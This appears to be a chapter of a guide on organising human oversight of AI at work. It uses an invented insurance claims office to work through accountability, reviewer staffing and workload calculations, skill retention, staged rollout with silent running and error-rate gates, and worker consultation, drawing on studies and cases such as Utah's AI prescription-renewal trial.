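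Official guidance can be unclear about who holds final responsibility. AESIA's guide assigns final responsibility for an AI system's actions to the people responsible for the system at the provider and at the organisation using it. But its section on automation bias describes final responsibility as inherent in the people who interact with the system. A manager could use the second passage to blame a reviewer for a failure the reviewer could not have prevented.

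Several signs suggest that a role has become a moral crumple zone:

- The job description lists many responsibilities but few powers.
- The overseer signs for decisions that they can't delay.
- Managers praise speed every week and mention accuracy only after a mistake.
- Incident reports name the reviewer but not the person who set the workload.

### One person answerable for each workflow

If everyone is responsible for a workflow, a fault like the one in the hiring case can continue because each overseer expects another to act. Customers also have nobody to complain to, and regulators can't find out who approved the system. Naming one responsible person for each workflow avoids these problems, provided that the organisation chooses someone with real control rather than a scapegoat.

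Britain's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms, which has applied to insurers since December 2018, requires each firm to write down what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager, but only if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators therefore look at what the manager did with their power over staff, budgets and systems, which is fairer than asking only whether something went wrong.

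At the claims office, the executive is answerable for the system. The audit lead knows more about its mistakes, but she can't hire handlers or end the supplier's contract. If the organisation had made her answerable for everything, it would only have shifted the blame from the handlers to her for failures she couldn't control either. A title such as "head of AI oversight" doesn't help unless its holder can stop the system without asking permission and can pay for the time that review takes.

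The executive, by contrast, has plenty of power but knows little about individual claims. The system owner might leave bad news out of a report, which is another reason for the audit lead to report directly to the executive. The arrangement also fails if one executive is answerable for so many workflows that they can't follow any of them.

The answerable executive has to explain what happened and put it right, but may not be the only person at fault. According to Sterz and colleagues, several people can be responsible for the same outcome if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to affect it. A handler is still responsible for never opening a document, and a system owner for ignoring three warnings from the audit lead.

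### New jobs in oversight

Some overseers do jobs that hardly existed before AI. Remote assistants, for example, help driverless taxis from an operations centre. *Fleet response*, a 2024 post by the American company Waymo, describes the work. When a car encounters something it can't interpret, such as an unusual arrangement of cones at roadworks, it can send a question to an assistant. The assistant looks at live images from the car's cameras and answers, or suggests a route. The assistant doesn't steer the car, which remains in control and can reject the suggestion.

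A remote assistant is therefore different from a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance. If a Waymo car hits something after an assistant answers its question, a fair judgement of the assistant would depend on what the cameras showed, how the question was presented, and how the car used the answer. Advertising the two jobs under one title would make it harder to train people for either and to judge them fairly.

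Germany's 2021 legislation on autonomous driving requires a comparable role, a "technical supervisor", for vehicles that drive without a person at the wheel. The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Their duties include assessing those proposals, responding to signals about the vehicle's condition, and contacting the passengers if the vehicle stops itself for safety.

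The law thus defines the supervisor's powers and duties. It also requires the vehicle's keeper to take out liability insurance that covers the supervisor, so the cost of an accident doesn't fall on the supervisor alone. Insurance can't protect them from criminal charges or unfair blame, but few office reviewers have even this much protection in writing.

In other fields, oversight more often becomes part of an existing profession. NHS standards in England require organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The claims office's audit lead would similarly need a handler's experience to recognise a bad decision, enough statistics to tell a pattern from a coincidence, and the standing to suspend a system that a fellow manager wants to keep running.

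## Staffing, workload and keeping skills

The claims office needs to know how long its oversight work takes before deciding how many of its 25 handlers to keep on claims. If it keeps too few, they will skim claims or leave them unread, however good the review screen is.

### How many reviewers the office needs

The estimate depends on the number of cases a day, the minutes each case takes, and the share of a shift that a person can spend on them. Under selective review, handlers fully review the 200 claims about which the system is least confident. They also audit 40 of the 800 claims that the system settles. At 12 minutes each, this comes to:

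(200 + 40) × 12 minutes = 2,880 minutes, or 48 hours a day

Six people could do this only if they reviewed claims for all eight hours of every shift. If reviewing takes up at most 70% of a shift, each person can review for 5.6 hours. Dividing the 48 hours of reviewing by 5.6 gives 8.6, so the office needs nine people. Each person has the other 2.4 hours for rest, reporting faults and discussing hard claims with colleagues.

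The office needs nine people at work every day. If leave, sickness and training take up 15% of working days, it must employ 11, plus the audit lead and the system owner.

The 12-minute figure may also be too low, because it was the average for all claims and the doubtful ones are probably harder. If each doubtful claim took 18 minutes, the daily work would rise to 68 hours and the office would need 13 people. The office should therefore time a sample of doubtful claims before it moves anyone to another job.

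### Where the 70% limit comes from

The limit comes from research on people who control aircraft and weapons. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011) summarise the main studies in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*. In 1978 Schmidt found in air traffic control simulations that delays grew rapidly once controllers were busy 65% to 75% of the time. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study of people controlling several uncrewed aircraft found the same.

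Queueing theory helps to explain why delays grow so quickly as people get busier. Suppose tasks arrive at random, vary in length and go to one person, who is busy for a share *ρ* of the time. In the standard model, the average wait before that person starts a task is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average task length. The average wait is therefore one task length when the person is busy half the time, 2.3 task lengths at 70% and nine at 90%.

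Errors may not have such a clear threshold. Lee and colleagues had 28 students with no air traffic control experience set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students made more errors when they were busy for more of the time. In the researchers' straight-line model, the chance of an error rises from about 28% when a person is busy a third of the time to 36% when they are busy 90% of the time. Each trial lasted at most 20 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about an eight-hour shift.

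For the claims office, 70% is a sensible allowance but not a proven limit. Unlike an aircraft, a claim can wait until the next morning. At 85% the office would need eight reviewers instead of nine, so getting the limit wrong would matter less than misjudging how long each claim takes.

### Supervising several agents at once

The calculation is different when one person looks after several machines that mostly run by themselves. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. Fan-out depends on how long a robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and on how much effort the person must then spend helping it.

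Suppose the claims office uses AI agents that each run for 18 minutes and then need three minutes of a supervisor's time. Each agent takes up three minutes of every 21, or a seventh of the supervisor's attention, so a supervisor who never paused could look after seven:

fan-out = 18 / 3 + 1 = 7

While the supervisor spends three minutes helping one agent, six others can be running. That one agent is the "plus one".

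If the supervisor should be busy at most 70% of the time, the ceiling is 70% of seven agents, or 4.9. This rounds down to four, because five agents would take up 71% of the supervisor's time.

Even four agents may be too many, because the calculation assumes that they stop one after another. An agent stops when it meets a problem, and two can do so at the same time. The table shows results from a standard queueing model in which agents stop at random and the time needed to help them varies around an average of three minutes.

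| Agents per supervisor | Chance that the supervisor is already busy when an agent stops | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.4 minutes |
| 3 | 28% | 1.0 minutes |
| 4 | 41% | 1.6 minutes |
| 7 | 74% | 4.8 minutes |

A wait of 1.6 minutes does no harm if the agent is drafting a letter, but if it has stopped halfway through changing a customer's bank details, the office may want to limit each supervisor to two agents. The model also assumes that the agents stop independently of one another, but they will all stop at once if the policy database fails.

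A supervisor may also not notice that an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = time unattended / (time per intervention + waiting time) + 1

At the claims office, an average wait of three minutes would reduce the ceiling from seven to four, even if the supervisor never paused. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with a simulation in which each operator supervised four uncrewed military aircraft. Including waiting times reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated version in which operators managed only exceptions. The operators worked to tight deadlines on combat missions, so these percentages may not apply to an office.

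Interventions also tend to take longer as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the person must choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan a solution and express it as an instruction. They think understanding each new situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else. If this step added one minute to each intervention at the claims office, the maximum would fall from seven agents to five, or from four to three with the 70% limit.

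Software can direct the supervisor to the agent that most needs help, but it may pick the wrong one. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so in a windstorm the guard sees only waving trees.

The organisation should measure the unattended time itself, up to the point where the agent's work becomes unacceptable. An agent that asks for help after 18 minutes may have gone wrong after ten. A November 2026 column in The Irish Times says that agents often fail silently, without the error messages that other software displays. It also quotes Brian Elliott, an adviser on the future of work, who has heard people recommend that engineers use ten agents at once but has learnt to run no more than two or three. His limit is based on one person's experience, but it is within the range the formula gives for short, frequent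 interventions.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

Researchers have studied the same question for driverless vehicles but have not agreed on an answer. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, earlier estimates ranged from two to 12 vehicles per person, largely because most studies mixed watching the vehicles with helping them. The study therefore tested watching alone, with 24 people who each monitored three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting. Stewart Birrell of Coventry University says five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the person.

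The figure of five is for monitoring alone, so a person who must also help the vehicles would probably manage fewer. It doesn't apply to remote assistants such as Waymo's, who respond to requests from the cars. If each car sent one request an hour and each request took a minute to answer, the fan-out formula would give a ceiling of 61 cars, or 42 with the 70% limit. Such numbers would be safe only if the cars could detect when they needed help and wait safely for it. Before copying another company's ratio, an organisation should therefore check that its own staff would be doing the same job.

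### When output grows faster than review

Software development shows what can happen when AI increases the amount of work to review and the number of reviewers doesn't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before the developer merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

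The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
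| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This would be expected if reviewers had no extra time for careful reading and handled the added work by approving it quickly.

He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may not have caught many in the first place. Or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI, and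 its figures on review only describe what happened there over time.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public AI projects run by 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. For developers who run fleets of agents, the figure fell below 30%. But other people were already reviewing only about 50% of these developers' work in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so the agents can't explain the whole gap.

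The claims office would face the same problem if it used the saved time to take on more customers. With 2,000 claims a day, reviews and audits would take 96 hours and need 18 people. The office should therefore base the number of reviewers on the number of claims, and recalculate it before agreeing to handle more claims.

### Mental fatigue

Supervising AI can also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, and links it to intensive oversight and to extra work created by AI. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced brain fry, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*,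 2026). Those affected reported 33% more decision fatigue (Allwork.Space, *Heavy AI Use Is Causing "Brain Fry" Among Workers, Study Finds*, 2026).

The survey asked whether people had ever felt this way, so the 14% doesn't show how many feel it in a normal week. It also can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, told Axios that the team had seen it in people known as high performers, who may also take on more work of every kind.

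Researchers from Microsoft and Imperial College London recommend that employers measure the demands of supervising AI and include them in job roles, according to The News International's *AI at work may create new psychological demands for employees, study warns*. At the claims office, this would mean writing the 5.6 hours of reviewing into the handler's job description. A manager who wanted more reviews would then have to remove some of the handler's other work or hire someone.

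### A job made up of hard cases

Before AI, a handler decided 40 claims a day, most of them straightforward. Under selective review, the system settles most of the easy ones and the handler spends the day on about 22 doubtful claims and four or five audits. Ian Jacobs, an industry analyst, writes in destinationCRM's *Bots Get Agency, You Get Monitored* that simple tasks used to give people "rhythm and breathing room", and that without them workers become a "human exception queue". This is an opinion, but counting hours would miss the strain he describes.

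*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies a work-design model called SMART to human oversight. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. Stimulation depends partly on using a variety of skills, and mastery depends partly on feedback.

Researchers held workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. They gave each person 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some said they felt useless, bored or tired. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest.

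The participants were students and young researchers doing an unfamiliar task for a few minutes, so their boredom is weak evidence of how a professional would feel after a year. They only drew their ideas for better screens on paper, so the workshops can't show whether such screens would improve oversight. Still, the participants regraded everything, and a conscientious claims handler might likewise redo every decision if nobody explained how overseeing a decision differs from making it.

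Applied to the claims office, the model suggests several changes:

- **Variety:** spread the audits through the day, so that handlers see ordinary claims between the doubtful ones, and give each handler a mixture of water, fire and theft.
- **Feedback:** tell handlers what happened to the claims they changed, including the results of complaints and audits. Otherwise they may never find out whether they were right.
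- **Autonomy:** let handlers choose the order of their work and how to investigate each claim.

Claims handlers' autonomy should not extend to choosing which claims they audit. In the workshops, some participants preferred to check the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to grade. Claims handlers might do the same, and the audits would then no longer represent the 800 claims the system settles.

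### Colonoscopy without the AI

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who monitor a machine lose the skill they need to take over from it. In his 2026 review, Sánchez found only one study that directly tested whether this happens to doctors who use AI. That study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, used records from four endoscopy centres in Poland. The doctors there had begun to use an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), but they still did some colonoscopies without it.

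The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. All 19 doctors were experienced.

| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

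The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The decline in adenoma detection could still have causes other than lost skill. Nobody randomly assigned the colonoscopies to the earlier or later period. If the patients examined without AI in the later period were healthier, doctors would have found fewer adenomas with the same skill. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other changes over time. Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but become less careful when the system was off. More practice wouldn't fix that, so it would require a different remedy.

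Sánchez last updated his search in August 2026 and found no later study that confirmed or contradicted the result. He calls it an early signal, which doesn't show that the loss lasts or happens in other specialties. He selected the studies by himself and didn't aim to include every one, so he may have missed some.

A hospital also has to weigh such a loss of skill against the benefit of using AI. In the colonoscopy trial described earlier, AI raised detection by more than 14 percentage points while it was in use. Weaker unaided skill matters most when the AI fails, misses something or isn't available.

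### Keeping people able to do the work

The Polish study measured a decline but did not test a way to prevent it. The choice between remedies therefore depends mainly on Bainbridge's argument that skill needs practice and feedback, and on what each remedy costs.

| Remedy | What people practise | Main weakness | Cost at the claims office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Judging ordinary cases | Rare problems seldom come up | Little, if handlers do the audits unaided |
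| Simulation | Rare problems and system failures | People know it is an exercise | Two hours a month for each handler |
| Rotation | Several kinds of work | Practice in each is occasional | Time to catch up after each move |
| Protected training | The routine cases that beginners no longer see | The benefit takes years to appear | Beginners' wages, and an hour of a senior handler's day for each |

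The office can give handlers some **regular unaided work** with almost no extra staff time by changing how they do the audits. A handler would see the form and photographs of a settled claim and decide it before seeing the system's decision. Each handler would decide four or five ordinary claims a day this way, and the audit would be more independent. Sánchez proposes a similar check of people's unaided competence, though he says researchers still have to establish whether it works as a safety measure. Nobody knows whether five claims a day are enough to maintain a skill that handlers built up by deciding 40 a day. The audits also give little practice in phoning people before a decision, because the office has already written to these customers.

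Simulation suits events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. For two hours a month, the office could switch the system off in a training room and have handlers decide closed claims from the original documents. The session could also include a summary drawn from the wrong claim, or a search that fails without warning. Handlers would learn at once whether they were right, which seldom happens with real claims. The value of the exercise depends on the cases chosen, and handlers who expect planted errors check more carefully than they would in normal work.

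**Rotation** is most useful for the handlers who have moved to other work, because the office would have to call them back if the system failed. If each of them spent one day a month on claims, they would keep some of their skill and learn about changes to policies and prices. They could do some of that day's reviews, which would recover part of the cost. But a rotation that only moves people between reviewing and answering complaints gives them no practice in deciding claims.

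Beginners need **protected training** because they have no skill to maintain yet. A new handler used to learn from dozens of easy claims a day before attempting a hard one, but the system now settles most of them. The office could give each trainee 20 easy claims a day to decide without seeing the system's answer, and have a senior handler spend an hour a day per trainee going over five of them. With two trainees, this would raise the daily work from 48 hours to 50, which nine people can just manage within the 70% limit.

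Reserving the 20 claims for trainees will always look wasteful, because the system could settle them in seconds. A manager who is short of money or staff will be tempted to give them back to the system, and nothing will go wrong that month. The executive who answers for the workflow should therefore fix the number of reserved claims in the budget, so that the system owner can't reduce it alone.

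## Introducing the change in stages

The claims office has planned who decides what, who checks and how many people it needs, but several figures behind the plan are still assumptions. For example, nobody has yet shown that only 1% of the system's confident proposals are wrong. If the office introduced the whole plan at once and the true figure was 3%, it would find out from customers' complaints.

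The Energy Institute calls an overnight change the "big bang" approach. It can suit a service that works only if everyone changes at once, as when the London Stock Exchange moved to electronic trading in the 1980s. Claims don't depend on each other, so the office can give the system authority a little at a time. The institute also describes a hospital ward that introduced electronic prescribing more gradually, taking fewer patients for a while and letting staff return to the old system if anything went wrong.

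### Four stages and their conditions

The stages below lead to the selective design, in which handlers review the 200 doubtful claims a day and the system settles the rest. The conditions are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Before it starts | Before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system makes proposals that handlers can't see, and handlers decide every claim as before | The record of the old work and the failure analysis are complete | The error rate on confident claims has an upper limit of 1.5% or less |
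| Reviewed pilot | Five handlers see the proposals and decide 200 claims a day; the other 20 work as before | The five have trained on real claims, and the audit lead can stop the system | The five are at least as accurate as the others and keep to the planned times |
| Limited release | The system settles 100 small, confident claims a day without approval, and handlers check all of them afterwards | The office has rehearsed a system failure | Eight weeks pass with the upper limit still at 1.5% or less |
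| Wider release | The system settles up to 800 claims a day, and handlers audit 40 of them | Enough reviewers are at work every day | Monitoring continues for as long as the office uses the system |

The executive approves each step forward, using evidence from the audit lead. Stepping back should be easier, so either the audit lead or the system owner can order it immediately, without anyone else's approval. If a step back required a meeting, the system would keep settling claims until the meeting took place.

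The office should set these conditions before it sees any results, because a manager who has already promised the savings to the board will be tempted to accept 1.7% as close enough to 1.5%. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likewise advises organisations to define measurable acceptance criteria before release, and to judge an agent on many runs instead of a single output.

A step back may be necessary even if the error rate hasn't changed. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that look after computer services, recommends returning an agent to silent running if it takes more unsupported actions or if the monitoring data no longer cover the same things. The claims office should do the same when it introduces a new version of the model, new policy wording or a new app for photographs, because the earlier results describe a different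 system. The survey also says that an agent should earn more authority through how it has used the authority it already has, not through the model's capability, so the office shouldn't skip a stage because a supplier announces a better model.

Software can make some of these decisions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends limited releases that roll back automatically when the system breaks a set limit, so that stopping it doesn't depend on someone being willing to intervene. However, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't undo what the system has already done in the outside world. If the claims system has sent letters and paid money, someone must reopen the claims and write to the customers, and the plan for stepping back should name that person.

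Some organisations let users decide when to stop approving each action. At the Brazilian technology company Zup, developers using an internal coding agent could either approve every file edit and command or let the agent work with few interruptions. According to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), they typically started with approval and switched as their confidence grew. Confidence is weak evidence of reliability, since a long run of acceptable results also makes people less watchful. Zup's code still had to pass automated checks before it reached customers, but a claims handler who stopped reading proposals would have no such safeguard.

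### What silent running can show

Hospitals already use silent running, also called shadow mode or a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that hid an AI system's outputs from radiologists and other clinicians. The system therefore couldn't delay care or bias anyone's judgement. The results helped the team choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

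*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for smaller companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline. One reason is that it can reveal corrections employees make without telling anyone. At the claims office, for example, customers might often give the number of an expired policy, and handlers might look up the right one without thinking of it as a task. The system would take the number as given and propose refusing the claim.

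But silent running can't show how people will behave once they see the proposals. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore divides the questions between two stages. The silent stage covers whether the data arrive, how quickly the model responds, how it performs for different groups, and how often it is run on patients it doesn't support. Automation bias, overrides and effects on the workflow can be assessed only once clinicians use the model, so a pilot is needed even if the silent results are excellent.

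The silent stage has no standard length or pass mark, so an organisation has to set and justify its own. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI after development, reports that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance. It also finds little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

The claims office also has to decide what counts as a right answer. *The silent trial*, a 2022 article, describes a test of a model for kidney obstruction that defined the condition by whether the patient had surgery. The article acknowledges that surgery could depend on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgement as well as on the disease. Similarly, if the office treated every original decision as correct, it would blame the system for disagreements caused by a handler's mistake.

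### Working through one gate

During silent running at the invented office, a senior handler settles every disagreement between a handler's decision and the system's proposal. The office finds that the system's proposals were wrong for 30 of 3,000 claims it had marked as confident, an error rate of 1.0%.

Another 3,000 claims would probably give a slightly different figure, so the office calculates a 95% interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the result. Wilson's method, which suits rare errors better than the simplest formula, gives about 0.7% to 1.4%. The upper end is below 1.5%, so the system passes the gate, though it would have failed with 32 wrong proposals instead of 30.

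The result depends on the number of claims checked as well as the error rate. If the office had checked only 500 claims and found five wrong proposals, the rate would still be 1.0%, but the interval would run from about 0.4% to 2.3% and the system would not pass. The office would then need to check more claims, because the failure would reflect too little data rather than a bad system.

The 1.5% limit comes from the 30 mistakes a day that handlers made without AI. At that rate, the system would make 12 mistakes on the 800 confident claims. The earlier estimate for the 200 doubtful claims assumed that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong proposals. If they caught only half, those claims would have about 18 mistakes, including correct proposals that reviewers wrongly changed. The total would still be just under 30, so the limit allows for reviewers doing much worse than planned.

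The office receives 3,000 confident claims in about four days, but a sample taken over four days in July would include no claims for frozen pipes. The interval accounts only for chance, not for seasonal differences in claims, so the office should spread the sample over several weeks and repeat the test in winter.

The system can also pass overall but still make too many errors on one type of claim. If the sample included only 60 fire claims and the system got them all right, its true error rate on fire claims could still be as high as about 5%. The office should keep reviewing fire claims until the sample includes more of them.

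The 30 errors don't include claims on which the handler and the system made the same mistake. These shared mistakes don't affect the comparison with the old process, since the handler would have made them anyway, but they still harm customers. Senior handlers would need 100 hours to decide again 500 of the claims on which the handler and the system agreed. Even if they found no shared mistakes, up to about 0.6% of all such claims could contain one.

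### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a public trial of staged release. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew clinicians' prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The system can't start a treatment, change one or renew controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) set the trial's length at 12 months.

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews renewals for 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and in the second, doctors review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the prescriptions reach one, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The third phase uses random samples. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, also describes the second phase as a review of every decision,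 but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases. This difference matters because a 10% sample would miss most rare mistakes.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors supported renewal in 97% of cases. When the system referred a case to a doctor instead, the doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

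These results are not enough to decide whether the system should move to the next phase. The 250-patient limit sets how many cases to collect, but not how good the results must be. Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz also said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The first results would then apply to a version no longer in use, and the doctors would need to review the new version before the state relaxed its checks.

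The state has moved slowly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public progress report written after about three months, said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

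The state handled consultation less well. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it had begun, and in April asked for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The AI office later set up a joint working group with the board, and KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office now involves more stakeholders and experts in its trials. At least one of the three new trials Utah announced in October 2026, August AI's prescription refill trial, will also move from review in advance to review afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

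### Treating a staffing change as a safety change

Chemical plants and refineries have long used a procedure called management of change. Before altering equipment or a process, the company must record the reason, the possible effects on safety, the procedures it must rewrite and how long the change will last. Someone with the authority must then approve it. Offices can borrow the idea that removing people can count as such a change, even if all the equipment stays the same.

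Regulators learned this from accidents. In 1992 fires killed five employees at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, England, while workers were cleaning a vessel. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, explains that a recent reorganisation had left the task to inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked manager. In 2005 explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2013) concluded that poorly managed mergers, leadership changes and budget cuts had contributed to the danger.

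The CSB had asked the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to require a review of changes in staffing levels, staff experience and budgets. OSHA instead told its regional administrators, in the memorandum *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), that the existing rule already covered such changes if they affected a hazardous process. For example, a company must review a cut in the number of plant operators before making it, because those who remain may be unable to follow the plant's procedures. It doesn't need to review changes to administrative staff whose work is unrelated to operations. The CSB rated OSHA's response unacceptable.

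Contra Costa County in California, which has several refineries, goes further. Guidance from Contra Costa Health directly covers cuts in operating positions and requires companies to consult employees and their representatives.

None of these rules applies to an insurance office, but three parts of HSE's guidance are worth copying. The first is to list every task each person does now, including the informal ones, and find out who will do it after the change. Suppose one handler regularly phones local builders to ask what repairs cost. If the office moves her to complaints, the calls will stop, and the office will have no record of why it has begun to overpay.

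HSE also recommends testing the new arrangement against foreseeable emergencies. If a storm doubled the number of claims, the reviews and audits would take 96 hours a day. The nine reviewers at work would have only 72 hours between them, even if they took no breaks. Before releasing anyone, the office would need a way to call in other people.

The third part is timing. HSE tells companies not to reduce staff until they have completed the actions that the safety assessment requires, and to expect more work during the transition even if they will need fewer people afterwards. It also advises them to review the change again after, for example, six months to a year, and to be ready to reverse it. An office that keeps only 11 handlers can't easily return to deciding 1,000 claims a day without AI, even if its plan allows for that.

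This advice comes from investigations and regulators' experience, not from a comparison of companies that did and didn't follow it. The full procedure would also be excessive for a small change in an office, so the claims office could use a one-page form whenever it changes the number of reviewers, their experience or the time they have for each claim.

### Informing workers and involving them

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. It doesn't require employers to ask for their agreement. Separate transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Angene (2026) explains in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* that the part most relevant to employers concerns labelling deepfakes and some AI-generated publications.

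The claims system itself probably isn't high-risk, but the office could accidentally create a high-risk system by using AI to evaluate handlers' performance from their review records, which could count as one of the Act's sensitive employment uses.

Other laws may give workers more say. A 2002 EU directive requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, also have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This right would probably cover a review screen that records each handler's choices and times. The employer would then need the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board.

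Consultation also seems to improve results, though the evidence is mixed. In an experiment published in 1948, Lester Coch and John French changed the jobs of workers in an American pyjama factory. They simply told one group about the change, and 17% of its members left within 40 days. Two other groups helped to design the change, and their output recovered quickly and rose above its old level. But the groups were very small, and a later version in a Norwegian shoe factory found no difference in output.

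In 2022, the OECD surveyed about 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in seven countries on AI. Workers reported better outcomes where employers had consulted them or their representatives. The survey can't show that consultation was the cause, because employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

A case from the Energy Institute's guidance suggests how participation can help. Controllers at a bus company distrusted a new monitoring system because they feared it would make their job, which people were promoted into, less important. The developers spent time with them, let them try a prototype and changed it in response to their comments. Users rated the finished system higher than the old one and performed their tasks better with it. At another organisation, users helped to design an electronic log for shift handovers but still found it too slow. The designers had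 expected them to fill it in throughout the shift, but they tried to do it all at the end and emailed colleagues instead. Staff therefore need a way to get changes made after the release as well as before.

HSE asks for staff to take an active part in decisions, not just be consulted, because they know how the work is really done. Handlers at the claims office could help choose the pilot claims and write the conditions for stepping back. Herrmann gives another reason to involve them: management's rules take effect only as far as people adopt them in their everyday work.

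The Energy Institute suggests scoring how the change would affect each job, from −5 for a serious disadvantage to 5 for a large benefit, on points such as variety, workload, status and career prospects. A positive total suggests that people will accept the change. The office should also look at the separate scores, because a handler might oppose a system that threatens their job, however many smaller benefits it brings, such as easier paperwork.

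Workers may also hide their use of AI. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said they had concealed their use of AI or presented its output as their own work. Some may fear discipline, while others may not want to look replaceable or be given more work once a manager learns how quickly they finish. If some handlers at the claims office secretly use a chatbot during silent running, before release, the office's figures for unaided work will be wrong. The office should ask handlers about this on the same terms as other informal practices.

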